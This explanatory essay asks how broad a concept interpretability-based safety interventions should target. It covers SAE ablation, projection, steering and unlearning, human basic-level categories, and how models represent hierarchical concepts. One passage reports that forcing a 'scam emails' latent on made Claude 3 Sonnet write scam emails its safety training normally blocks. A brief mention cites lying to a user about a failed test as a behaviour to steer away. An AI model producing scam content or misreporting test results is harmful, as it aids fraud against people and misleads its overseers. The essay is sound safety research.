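# At what level of concept granularity should interpretability-based safety interventions operate?

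## What is being chosen when an intervention targets a concept?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work looks for internal patterns that represent concepts, such as a city, a grammatical gender, or a kind of crime. Researchers who find such a pattern can weaken it, delete it, or retrain the model until the knowledge behind it is gone. Developers hope to use these interventions for safety, for instance to stop a chatbot from helping scammers.

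A developer who targets a concept has to choose its granularity, meaning how wide the target is. To guard against scams, for example, the developer could target fraud as a whole, phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), or one kind of phishing, such as fake messages from a bank. An intervention with too narrow a target misses some harmful cases, while one with too wide a target removes useful abilities along with harmful ones.

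### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token. This list, called the activation, is a vector, or an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

Most interventions rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in that space. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as a sum. If a passage involves concepts with vectors c₁ to cₙ, its activation is

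h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

In this picture, the activation h for an email that impersonates a bank contains a vector for email, one for banks, one for deceit and so on. The dot product h·v measures how much of a concept is present, where v is a unit vector in that concept's direction.

A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores concepts as directions that are almost at right angles. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of such directions. This matters for safety work because the directions overlap slightly, so removing one also removes a small part of others.

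The linear representation hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are), and list counterexamples to the strong version, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. They argue that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Zhang and McCoy point out that a plain sum of vectors loses order and roles, so the sum of "bank", "customer" and "deceive" does not record who deceives whom. A developer therefore cannot assume that fraud has a single direction just because the Golden Gate Bridge does.

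### Sparse autoencoders

To find directions without naming them in advance, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has two parts. Its encoder decides whether the latent fires, and how strongly:

fᵢ(h) = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Its decoder direction dᵢ is the arrow that the latent adds when it fires, so the reconstructed activation is

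ĥ = b₀ + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + fₘ(h)dₘ

Training adjusts wᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and b₀ to make a loss as small as possible. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which amounts to

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active latents and multiplies the sum by λ. The penalty favors describing each activation with few latents, and a person can often interpret those few. For their own SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, He and colleagues use a newer penalty that counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths.

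The dictionary can contain millions of latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic then had in production. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a given token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. SAEs are trained without concept labels. Afterwards, a person or another model names each latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly.

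### Four ways to act on a concept

With an SAE in hand, the simplest operation is ablation. Suppose latent i tracks phishing. Ablating it means setting fᵢ to zero, and if everything else in the activation stays as it was, the result is

h′ = h − fᵢ(h)dᵢ

Ablating a latent changes nothing on a token where the latent does not fire. It also does not remove any part of the concept in the unexplained remainder, because researchers normally leave that remainder in place when they intervene.

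Projection needs no SAE, only a direction v, which may come from labelled examples. It subtracts everything that the activation has along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

After projection, h′·v is zero for every input, whether or not any latent fired. Projection also shortens the directions of other concepts, and the more they overlap with v, the more they shrink. If v is the direction for fraud, and the direction for fraud prevention has a cosine of 0.6 with it, projection shortens the fraud prevention direction to 0.8 of its length, since √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Some concepts take up several directions, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) treats erasure in that general form, with one subspace to keep and an orthogonal one to neutralise.

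*LEACE* (2023) shows that an oblique projection can hide a concept from every linear classifier while generally changing the activations less than orthogonal projection, the more obvious choice. Erasure still loses useful information when concepts are correlated in the world. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that screens CVs. Because professions correlate with gender, erasing gender can also make the classifier worse at predicting profession.

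Steering adds a direction instead of taking one out:

h′ = h + αv

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a common way to intervene on a behaviour. The method takes the average activations on examples that show the behaviour, subtracts the average on examples that do not, scales the difference to length one, and adds α times the result to the activations at one layer for every token. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. The added vector has the same size whether or not the concept is present.

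Steering can also swap one concept for another. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) test this in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They take the prompt "Paris is part of", subtract a direction for "part of: France", add one for "part of: Germany", and check whether the model now ranks Germany above France. In Llama 3.1 8B, such swaps succeeded 56% of the time, averaged over five domains, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. This is decent evidence that broad concepts of this sort have directions that affect the model's behavior.

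Side effects are harder to predict than cosine similarity suggests. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures 67 behaviours in three models and finds that side effects are widespread and often asymmetric, in that steering towards A may amplify B while steering towards B suppresses A. Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of the pattern of side effects.

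Unlearning changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, whereas ablation, projection and steering, as described here, change its activations while it runs. A developer assembles a forget set of examples to remove and usually a retain set of examples to protect, though *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) does not use a retain set. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), the traditional goal is a model that behaves like one trained without the forget set.

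In unlearning, the examples in the forget set determine how broad the target concept is. The target is narrow if the set contains only fake bank messages and broad if it draws on every kind of fraud. Choosing the examples well is laborious, and *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) notes that an expert-made forget set for hazardous knowledge may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

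### Missed cases and collateral damage

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls one feature the parent of another if the parent is present whenever the child is. If phishing counts as a kind of fraud, then fraud is the parent of phishing, even though plenty of fraud is not phishing. Phishing is in turn the parent of fake bank messages.

Coverage is the share of target cases that an intervention affects. Collateral damage is the loss it causes outside the target, and specificity is the degree to which its effect is confined to the target. An intervention that made the model refuse every request would have full coverage but no specificity.

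For a latent, the nearest measures are recall (the share of true cases on which it fires) and precision (the share of its firings that are true cases). Chanin and colleagues measured both for latents that track the first letter of a word. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have low precision and high recall.

Unlearning researchers call the two failures under-forgetting and over-forgetting. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster from a small Llama model. After one method, RMU, the model still revealed 4% of the facts when asked directly, and 80% once they added indirect questions that never named the shuttle. Unlearning also damaged unrelated abilities. When trained on an older dataset, five of the six methods left the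 model unable to say which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger".

Coverage also depends on what one counts as the target. Suppose that of 100 fraudulent requests 40 are for phishing, and 10 of those 40 are for fake bank messages. A flawless intervention on fake bank messages covers all of its own concept, a quarter of phishing and a tenth of fraud. To compare levels fairly, one has to fix the harm in advance and count against that. With fraud as the harm, the trade looks roughly like this:

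| Target | Harmful requests it would miss | Harmless abilities it could damage |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (broad) | Few in principle; mainly schemes that the model does not represent as fraud | Teaching fraud prevention, auditing accounts, explaining criminal law, writing crime fiction |
| Phishing (intermediate) | Investment scams, forged invoices, false insurance claims | Training staff to spot phishing, building spam filters, explaining how to check a link |
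| Fake bank messages (narrow) | All of the above, plus fake parcel notices, tax refunds and job offers | Drafting a bank's genuine alerts, showing customers what a fake looks like |

The narrower concepts lower in the table put fewer abilities at risk, but some are always at risk because even a narrow concept has legitimate uses. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, with 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 concepts. Each pair contains a harmful use of a concept and a benign one. Social engineering, the manipulation of people on which phishing relies, accounts for 219 pairs. Four unlearning methods, tested across four models, reduced the models' memorisation of harmful text but did a poor job of separating benign uses from harmful ones.

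Kale and Harris had annotators merge rare, narrow variants into broader parent concepts. For example, SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a database query, went into database exploitation. The methods had to make the model forget the harmful side of all the concepts together, so the experiment does not show whether narrower targets would have done better.

Given a fixed set of harmful cases to prevent and abilities to protect, a developer can act on one broad target, many narrow ones at once, or a few at some level between. A broad target can catch kinds of fraud that nobody thought to list. Narrow targets miss those, but they let the developer leave out items with too many honest uses. However, a hundred narrow interventions, each with slight collateral damage, could together do as much damage as one broad intervention.

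### The concept a person names and the latent a dictionary contains

A person chooses a concept's level of granularity in words, but SAE training determines which latents exist, and those latents may not match the chosen level. A developer who wants to act on phishing may find no phishing latent, or several that each cover part of it.

The 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet contains a latent labelled "scam emails". When Templeton and colleagues forced it to a high value, the model could write a scam email that its safety training would ordinarily prevent. The label is about as specific as "phishing", but the texts that activate the latent most are largely old-style letters promising millions, some of them apparently parodies on discussion boards. They give little reason to expect it to fire on a terse text message that imitates a bank. The experiment also shows only that forcing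 the latent on can produce scam emails, not that they depend on it, so ablating it might not stop them. An intervention's coverage depends on how reliably the latent fires on everything its label describes. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found this harder to measure than whether a label fits when its latent fires.

Dictionary size affects which latents an intervention can target. "San Francisco" has one latent in the smallest of the three dictionaries, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, an example of feature splitting. Even the largest had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all, so a missing latent does not prove that the model lacks the concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubt that simply training larger SAEs will lead to one correct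 set of units, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. A latent may also have hidden exceptions because of feature absorption. For example, one that seems to track words starting with S does not activate on "short".

A person's concept may also divide things differently from the model's. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers reading the model's activations told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when distinguishing "my" stones from "your" stones. Black and white were real properties of the board, but the model had linearly represented whose stones they were instead.

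Bad labels are another source of error. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAE latents steer much better than an earlier benchmark suggested when their labels come from labelled datasets instead of a language model's descriptions, though plain prompting still works better. Some of SAE steering's poor record therefore came from picking the wrong latents. Wrong labels can also distort any comparison of a "broad" latent with a "narrow" one if the labels are the only evidence of their breadth.

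## Is there a best level of category for people?

People face a similar choice of granularity whenever they name an object. A kitchen chair can correctly be called "furniture", "a chair" or "a kitchen chair", but almost everyone says "chair". Psychologists call furniture the superordinate level, chair the basic level and kitchen chair the subordinate level. Most of their research on why people favour the basic level concerns everyday objects, but it also describes fairly precisely what a category gains and loses as it widens.

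### The experiments behind the basic level

*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) reported twelve experiments on the subject. It argued that attributes tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers, for example, are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur, so some ways of dividing up animals capture much more about their attributes than others. The paper was arguing against the view, then common in psychology and anthropology, that the world is a continuum which people learn to divide in arbitrary ways.

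The study used nine taxonomies: musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture, vehicles, trees, fish and birds. Each had one broad name, three middle names and six narrow ones, for 90 names in all. In the first experiment, twenty students listed attributes for each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them gave it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. In the second experiment, other students described the muscle movements they make when using each object. A movement counted if at least four students gave it at the same point in the same sequence.

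| Taxonomy | Shared attributes (broad, middle, narrow) | Shared movements (broad, middle, narrow) |
|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 1, 8.3, 8.7 | 0, 16.7, 16.2 |
| Fruit | 3, 8.3, 9.5 | 4, 21.3, 20.5 |
| Tools | 3, 8.7, 9.2 | 2, 19.2, 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2, 8.3, 9.7 | 2, 19.0, 19.2 |
| Furniture | 0, 7.0, 7.8 | 1, 11.7, 12.3 |
| Vehicles | 1, 11.7, 16.8 | 1, 18.0, 18.2 |

The number of listed attributes jumps between the broad names and the middle ones. The corrected lists contain no attributes for furniture, but those for chairs include legs, a seat, a back and several more. "Kitchen chair" adds none. Likewise, people bend their knees and lower their weight onto any chair, but they make hardly any movements that are common to all furniture. Vehicles fit the pattern least well because narrow names such as "sports car" add about five attributes, though the middle names add more than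 ten.

Two experiments used shapes, which depend less on language. Rosch and colleagues traced the outlines of photographed objects, adjusted them to the same size and measured how much they overlapped. In 15 of 16 comparisons, two objects from the same basic category overlapped more than two objects that shared only a superordinate category. Objects from the same subordinate category overlapped more still, but the increase was much smaller. For the second experiment, they drew outlines halfway between two objects. When both objects came from one basic category, students could name 25 of 32 blends on average. When the objects came from different basic categories, such as a shirt and a shoe, students could not identify the superordinate category better than chance unless they could still make out one of the originals.

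People also use the basic level first. Students who heard a name and then saw a picture took 535 milliseconds to confirm a basic name, 591 for a superordinate one and 659 for a subordinate one. When other students named pictures freely, about 99% of their answers were basic names, even when the set contained two kinds of chair and "chair" did not tell them apart. The students mostly knew the other names, and the superordinate word was often more common in print, so neither ignorance nor word frequency explains the result. Three-year-olds who had to pick the two pictures of "the same kind of thing" from three were right 99% of the time when the pair shared a basic category, such as two cats, and 55% of the time when it shared only a superordinate one, such as a cat and a fish.

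These results support each other, but the choice of materials made that more likely. Rosch and colleagues left out broad categories that cut across many other taxonomies, such as food, and kept only objects that five judges had all placed under the same single superordinate. Harmful concepts rarely fit under just one category. An emailed forged invoice, for example, could count as phishing, invoice fraud or impersonation.

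Anthropologists had found that the names people give to plants and animals centre on the level of oak and trout, so Rosch and colleagues expected that level to be basic, but their students treated tree, fish and bird as basic. "Bird" had 14 shared attributes, and more specific categories like "sparrow" and "eagle" had only 16. Rosch and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that city dwellers don't know what distinguishes one kind of tree from another. If so, the basic level depends on the person as well as on the object.

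The basic level also does not sit at a fixed depth in a hierarchy. Wang and Cottrell (2015), in *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, had to rely on human judgements to pick out basic categories from the tree of 1,860 categories behind the image collection ImageNet, because "wolf" sits at height 2 in that tree, "dog" at height 5 and "fish" at height 9. Basic categories also differ in how many subcategories they have. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 basic things. Counting only the kinds listed by at least a tenth of the people asked, sunflowers had one kind, while dogs and pasta had 31 each.

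### Measuring how good a category is

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level as a compromise. People want to learn as much as possible about a thing from its category, which favours narrow categories. They also want to ignore differences that don't matter for their purposes, which favours wide ones. Rosch and colleagues measured the balance with cue validity, the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature, or P(c | f).

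For any single feature, this probability never falls as the category widens. Every bird is an animal, so something with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. The widest category therefore always has the highest cue validity, or ties for it. Rosch and colleagues recognised this problem and explained in a footnote that their total for a category is the sum of the cue validities of the attributes its members have in common, not a probability. Furniture scores badly because its members have almost no attributes in common. The total then depends on what counts as "in common".

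The reverse measure, P(f | c), instead tends to be highest for narrow categories, because a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general is. Another psychologist, Gregory Jones, proposed multiplying the two measures. The product can be highest at a middle level, but in practice it seldom is.

Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, started instead from what categories are for. Their measure, category utility, treats a category as useful if knowing that something belongs to it helps a person guess its features. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, derive the formula from a guessing game:

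1. A player has to guess whether an unseen object has feature f. People in such games tend to match probabilities, so if 30% of objects have f, the player guesses "yes" 30% of the time. The chance that the object has f and the player says so is P(f) × P(f), or P(f)².
2. Someone tells the player that the object belongs to category c. The chance becomes P(f | c)².
3. The player gets this help only when the object is in c, which happens with probability P(c).

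Adding up the gain over all the features in the population gives

CU(c) = P(c) Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²]

Suppose a world contains eight kinds of object, all equally common. Half are furniture and half are vehicles. Furniture is divided into chairs and tables, and vehicles are divided into cars and trucks. Each of these four categories contains two of the eight kinds, such as kitchen chairs and living room chairs. Furniture and vehicles each have one feature that all their members share. Chairs, tables, cars and trucks each have three such features, and each of the eight kinds has one of its own.

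A player with no information scores 2 × (1/2)² + 12 × (1/4)² + 8 × (1/8)² = 1.375 on average. A player who hears "chair" knows that the object has the furniture feature and the three chair features, which scores 4 points. Each of the two kinds of chair also has its own feature, which the object has with probability 1/2, and these two features add 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. The gain is 4.5 − 1.375 = 3.125. Since a quarter of all objects are chairs, the utility of "chair" is 3.125 / 4, or about 0.78.

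| Category | P(c) | Score once the player knows the category | Gain over 1.375 | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 1/2 | 2.75 | 1.375 | 0.69 |
| Chair | 1/4 | 4.5 | 3.125 | 0.78 |
| Kitchen chair | 1/8 | 5 | 3.625 | 0.45 |

The player learns a little more from "kitchen chair" than from "chair", but "kitchen chair" applies half as often. "Furniture" applies twice as often as "chair", and the player learns much less from it. Jones's product, summed over the same features, is 5 for furniture, 4.5 for chairs and 2.75 for kitchen chairs, so the widest category still scores highest.

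The middle level does not always score highest in this formula. If furniture and vehicles had three features each, and chairs, tables, cars and trucks only one, the utility would be 0.94 for the superordinate level, 0.66 for the middle level and 0.39 for the subordinate level. The best level also depends on the surroundings. In a shop that sells only chairs, the player learns nothing from hearing "chair", so its utility is zero, while "kitchen chair" scores 0.25.

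Corter and Gluck first tested how well the formula matches people's behaviour using attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. All nine basic categories scored higher than both their superordinate and their subordinates. That test was too easy, because each superordinate made up the whole population and so scored zero by definition. When Corter and Gluck added an invented second superordinate that shared no features with the real one, only five of the nine basic categories still scored highest. They point out that real neighbours would share some features, and making the contrast less stark restored the result for two of the three fruits. The formula's results therefore depend on the comparison set, and are reliable only if that set is well chosen.

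Experiments with invented objects are better evidence, because the experimenter chooses which features the members of each category share. Murphy and Smith taught people names for 16 drawings of fictitious tools, designed so that the middle level would be basic. People confirmed middle-level names in 678 milliseconds, narrow ones in 723 and broad ones in 879. Category utility was also highest for the middle level, at 0.47. It was almost equal for the narrow and broad levels (0.30 and 0.31), so it did not predict that people would be slower with broad names than with narrow ones.

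Hoffmann and Ziessler built three hierarchies of eight drawings each, with the shared features arranged so that a different level should be basic in each. As intended, people's performance showed that the basic level was the top one in the first hierarchy, the middle one in the second and the bottom one in the third. Category utility was highest at the basic level in the second and third hierarchies, but tied between the top and middle levels in the first. This is the best reason to think that people prefer the level at which features cluster and have no built-in preference for middle levels.

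Corter and Gluck also show that replacing the squares with logarithms, which gives a measure of information in the technical sense, barely changes how categories rank. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) builds on this idea. It proposes that people learn the categories that have the most mutual information with the features of their experiences, meaning that knowing the category removes as much uncertainty about those features as possible.

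### Experts, penguins and other exceptions

Murphy and Brownell proposed a simpler explanation in 1985, called differentiation. A category is easy to use if it is informative, so that its members are much alike, and distinctive, so that they differ from the members of neighbouring categories. Chairs are both informative and distinctive. Furniture is distinctive but not very informative, while kitchen chairs are informative but look a lot like living room chairs.

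Differentiation also predicts exceptions. A penguin looks unlike most other birds, so "penguin" should behave more like a basic category than "robin" does. Murphy and Brownell found that people confirm that a picture shows a penguin faster than they confirm that it shows a bird. Rosch and colleagues had already guessed that people may treat beanbag chairs as a separate basic category because they look and work so differently from other chairs.

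Expertise has a similar effect. Rosch and colleagues noticed that one of their subjects, a former airplane mechanic, could list far more attributes of airplanes than the others and pictured them from underneath, engines first. To follow this up, Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested dog experts and birdwatchers with at least ten years' experience, using each group as novices in the other's field. Outside their own field, people listed many new features for "dog" or "bird" and far fewer for particular breeds or species. In their own field, they listed almost as many for "robin", for example, as for "bird".

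Their speed in confirming names changed accordingly. The times are in milliseconds:

| Who, and what they saw | Narrow (robin, collie) | Basic (bird, dog) | Broad (animal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |

In free naming, birdwatchers used the narrow name for 74% of the birds, while dog experts used it for only 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor's explanation is that birdwatching consists largely of telling species apart, whereas dog experts mostly handle, train or breed one or two breeds. So the preferred level depends on what people use the categories for as well as how much they know.

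Tanaka and Taylor think expertise makes the subordinate level as easy to reach as the basic one. They do not conclude that the basic level itself moves, since dogs in general still share an overall shape, even for someone who can tell every breed apart. Category utility has trouble explaining even this equal access. In the furniture example, a kind comes up only half as often as its basic category, so it would need 22 features of its own to match that category's utility. The experts showed equal access without nearly so large an imbalance in features. Differentiation explains their results more easily because it ignores how common a category is.

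Whole cultures can differ in the same way. Tanaka and Taylor cite studies of the Tzeltal Maya, an agrarian people in Mexico, who identify common plants at the level of oak rather than tree. Tzeltal children learn those narrower names first.

Other findings favour broad categories. Tanaka and Taylor mention an experiment in which people recognised objects as fast at the superordinate level as at the basic level when the objects appeared in a fitting scene. When people see a photograph for a small fraction of a second, they can often tell that it contains an animal before they can tell which kind. Patients with semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of words and objects, tend to lose narrow distinctions first, so they may still know that a picture shows an animal after forgetting the word "dog".

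Children can learn basic categories before broader ones as well as before narrower ones. In one study that Wang and Cottrell summarise, children had mastered basic categories by the age of two and a half but subordinate ones only by five and a half. In other work they summarise, infants could tell tables from chairs at three months, before they showed any sensitivity to the difference between furniture and vehicles. The level that children learn first, the level that survives damage longest and the level that people recognise fastest from a glimpse may differ, so a level can only be best for a particular task.

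### From naming objects to targeting harms

The two parts of differentiation correspond roughly to an intervention's coverage and its collateral damage. An intervention is more likely to reach every member of a category if the members have a lot in common, and more likely to leave everything else alone if they differ clearly from it. Fraud seems hard to cover with one intervention, since a fake bank message and a pyramid scheme share little beyond deceit for money. Phishing messages also share a false sender, a pretext and a request for a password or payment. By this reasoning, phishing is a sensible first guess for a target, though nobody has run Rosch's tasks on kinds of fraud.

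The comparison is limited because different neighbours matter in the two cases. For someone naming chairs, the neighbours of a kitchen chair are other chairs. If a developer wants to stop all phishing, an intervention can confuse fake bank messages with fake parcel notices without harm, but confusing them with a bank's genuine alerts would block messages that people need. Those alerts may also resemble the fake bank messages more closely than the parcel notices do. A developer should therefore measure how distinct a concept is from the harmless uses that need protecting, rather than from the other branches of a taxonomy of harms.

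Category utility also assumes a different goal from that of a safety intervention. Corter and Gluck add up all the features because people have changing needs and may want to predict any feature. A safety intervention mainly needs to predict one, whether a request is harmful. The formula treats every correct guess as equally valuable, which Corter and Gluck list as a limitation, though they say weights would be easy to add. Because the formula weights by P(c), it also gives a rare category a low score however much damage its members can do. The theory doesn't specify how many harmless requests it is worth spoiling to stop one harmful one.

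Given the findings on expertise, a fraud investigator asked to list the concepts worth removing would probably name narrower ones than a software engineer would, and neither list would be wrong. In Pedrotti and colleagues' data, a basic name covered anywhere from 1 to 31 common kinds, so replacing an intermediate target with narrow ones could take one intervention or dozens.

The largest gap concerns abstract behaviours such as deception. Rosch and colleagues limited their claims to concrete objects and noted that categories like causality and democracy have no shape or characteristic movement to measure. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen, 2020) lists later studies that report basic-level effects for events, geographical features and sounds, and Tanaka and Taylor mention similar work on emotions and personality traits. Personality traits are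 probably the closest of these to what a developer would want to steer in a model, but a trait is different from a behaviour such as lying to a user about a failed test.

Expertise may not make abstract categories more distinct. In Tanaka and Taylor's study, both experts and novices listed features for each breed or species that overlapped little with those of the others. Murphy and Wright studied categories used in psychological assessment and found that expert clinical psychologists' categories were less distinct from one another than those of child counsellors and undergraduates. Someone who knows a lot about deception may see more of what its varieties share and find it harder to draw boundaries between them.

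## Do AI models organise concepts by level as people do?

Models learn from text and captions that people wrote, so they have had ample opportunity to learn the human preference for "chair" over "furniture" or "kitchen chair". They may or may not organise concepts that way internally, which matters because interventions act on the internal organisation.

### What models call things

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested two models that accept images, Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 7B-D. They showed each model 50 pictures from each of 565 categories in Ecoset, an image collection sorted by common concrete nouns, and asked it to describe the main subject "in minimal words". They counted an answer as basic if it contained the category's name, such as "An airplane on a runway" for airplanes.

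They then repeated the test with an expert prompt. The model had to name the kind of expert who deals with the object, declare itself one, and describe the object in that role. Worked out from their counts, the shares of basic answers were:

| Pictures and prompt | Llama 3.2 Vision | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| All, plain prompt | 60% | 52% |
| Living things, plain prompt | 63% | 54% |
| Non-living things, plain prompt | 59% | 51% |
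| All, expert prompt | 54% | 49% |
| Living things, expert prompt | 60% | 49% |
| Non-living things, expert prompt | 51% | 49% |

Sawyer and colleagues interpret all three patterns as human-like. The models mostly use basic names, use them a little more for living things, and use them less when playing an expert, much as birdwatchers are more likely than other people to say "robin" instead of "bird".

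The overall preference is believable, but it is far weaker than the 99% that Rosch and colleagues found in students, and the scoring measures it imprecisely. An answer without the category's name could be narrower, broader, a synonym or wrong, and some narrow names count as basic because they contain the basic name, as "sports car" contains "car". The expert result is the least certain of the three. Answers to both prompts were limited to 30 tokens, and announcing a profession uses some of them, so a few answers may have ended before naming the object. Showing that the models moved to narrower names would require counting those names.

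Pedrotti and colleagues studied concepts below the basic level. They gave eight models the task they had given Italian speakers, listing kinds of 187 basic-level concepts, and checked whether each answer occurred at least once in a large collection of Italian web text. On average 67% did, ranging from 53% for Mistral 7B to 82% for Llama 3.1 70B. The share was highest for foods (85%) and lowest for plants (52%). People also produced the largest number of common kinds for foods and the smallest for plants, but overall the models' categories matched people's poorly.

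Many of the failures were plausible inventions. The 70B Llama model invented a "red California fir" on the pattern of real names like "Douglas fir", and it turned a five-armed candelabrum into one with thirteen arms. Larger models did better, and all the models tested are now old, so current ones probably invent less. A developer who asks a model to list every kind of phishing, so that each can be targeted, should still check that the kinds are real.

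### What a child adds to its parent

None of this reveals how a model stores "bird" in relation to "animal". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of that. It concerns the last step of a language model, where every word y in the vocabulary has a vector g(y) and the model picks the next word with a probability proportional to exp(h·g(y)). Adding a vector v to the final activation h therefore changes the log odds between two words by

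v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

The argument then runs as follows:

1. An ideal vector a for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring any of them. So a·g(y) has to be the same for "dog", "robin" and every other animal word. It also has to be the same for all other words, and a suitable choice of origin makes that second value zero.
2. Park and colleagues choose the length of a so that a·g(y) equals a·a for every animal word. They do the same for "bird", with a vector b.
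3. The difference b − a then has one value on bird words, another on words for other animals, and zero on everything else. It acts as a contrast between birds and other animals.
4. Strengthening "animal" should not change the odds of a bird against some other animal, which requires a·(b − a) = 0.

So the vector for "bird" is the "animal" vector plus a part at right angles to it. The part that "robin" adds to "bird" is also at right angles to the part that "bird" adds to "animal".

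The last step depends on how one measures angles. Park and colleagues use a measure that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender. They approximate this measure by whitening the word vectors, which means recentring and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction.

Two dimensions are enough to show why this matters for interventions. Let fraud be (3, 0) and let phishing be (3, 2), so that phishing's own part is (0, 2). Projecting out different directions gives:

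| Direction removed | Fraud in general becomes | Phishing becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing's own part, (0, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Fraud, (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Phishing's whole vector, (3, 2) | (0.92, −1.38) | (0, 0) |

Removing only the part of the representation that is specific to phishing leaves fraud untouched, but the model still represents a phishing request as fraud of some unspecified kind and may still help with it. Removing fraud leaves the part specific to phishing, and a developer can't tell from the geometry whether that part is enough for the model to write a convincing email.

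Removing the whole vector for phishing also removes more than two-thirds of fraud. A developer could do this accidentally by comparing phishing emails with ordinary text. The two sets differ in fraud as well as in phishing, so the comparison gives a direction close to the whole vector. Isolating the part specific to phishing requires comparing phishing emails with other frauds.

If phishing's own part were not at right angles to fraud, removing it would weaken fraud too, as projection does to any overlapping direction.

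### Does the geometry hold up?

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Google's Gemma 2B with WordNet, a database that sorts English words into broader and narrower categories. They used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each concept, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. As predicted, the held-out words had nearly the full value along the concept's vector, while random words had a value near zero. The vector from a parent concept to its child was also nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

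Steering also worked on average. Adding a plant-to-animal direction raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log odds between mammal and reptile words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2. A shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds for an individual pair of words by more than three. A broad intervention can therefore disturb particular narrower concepts even when it barely changes the average balance among them.

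*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles are trivial. Its authors ran the same code on categories filled with random objects, and on random, untrained word vectors, and saw the same pattern. They attribute it to whitening, which pushes all the word vectors towards right angles with one another. Suppose "spoon", "Tuesday" and "gravel" have vectors of length one at right angles. Let the three words form a parent category, with their average as its vector, and let "spoon" alone be the child category. The parent's dot product with the child is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The child vector minus the parent vector is therefore exactly at right angles to the parent, even though the category is meaningless.

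Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. But random directions in a space that large have cosines of about 0.02, which is close enough to perpendicular for the pattern to appear.

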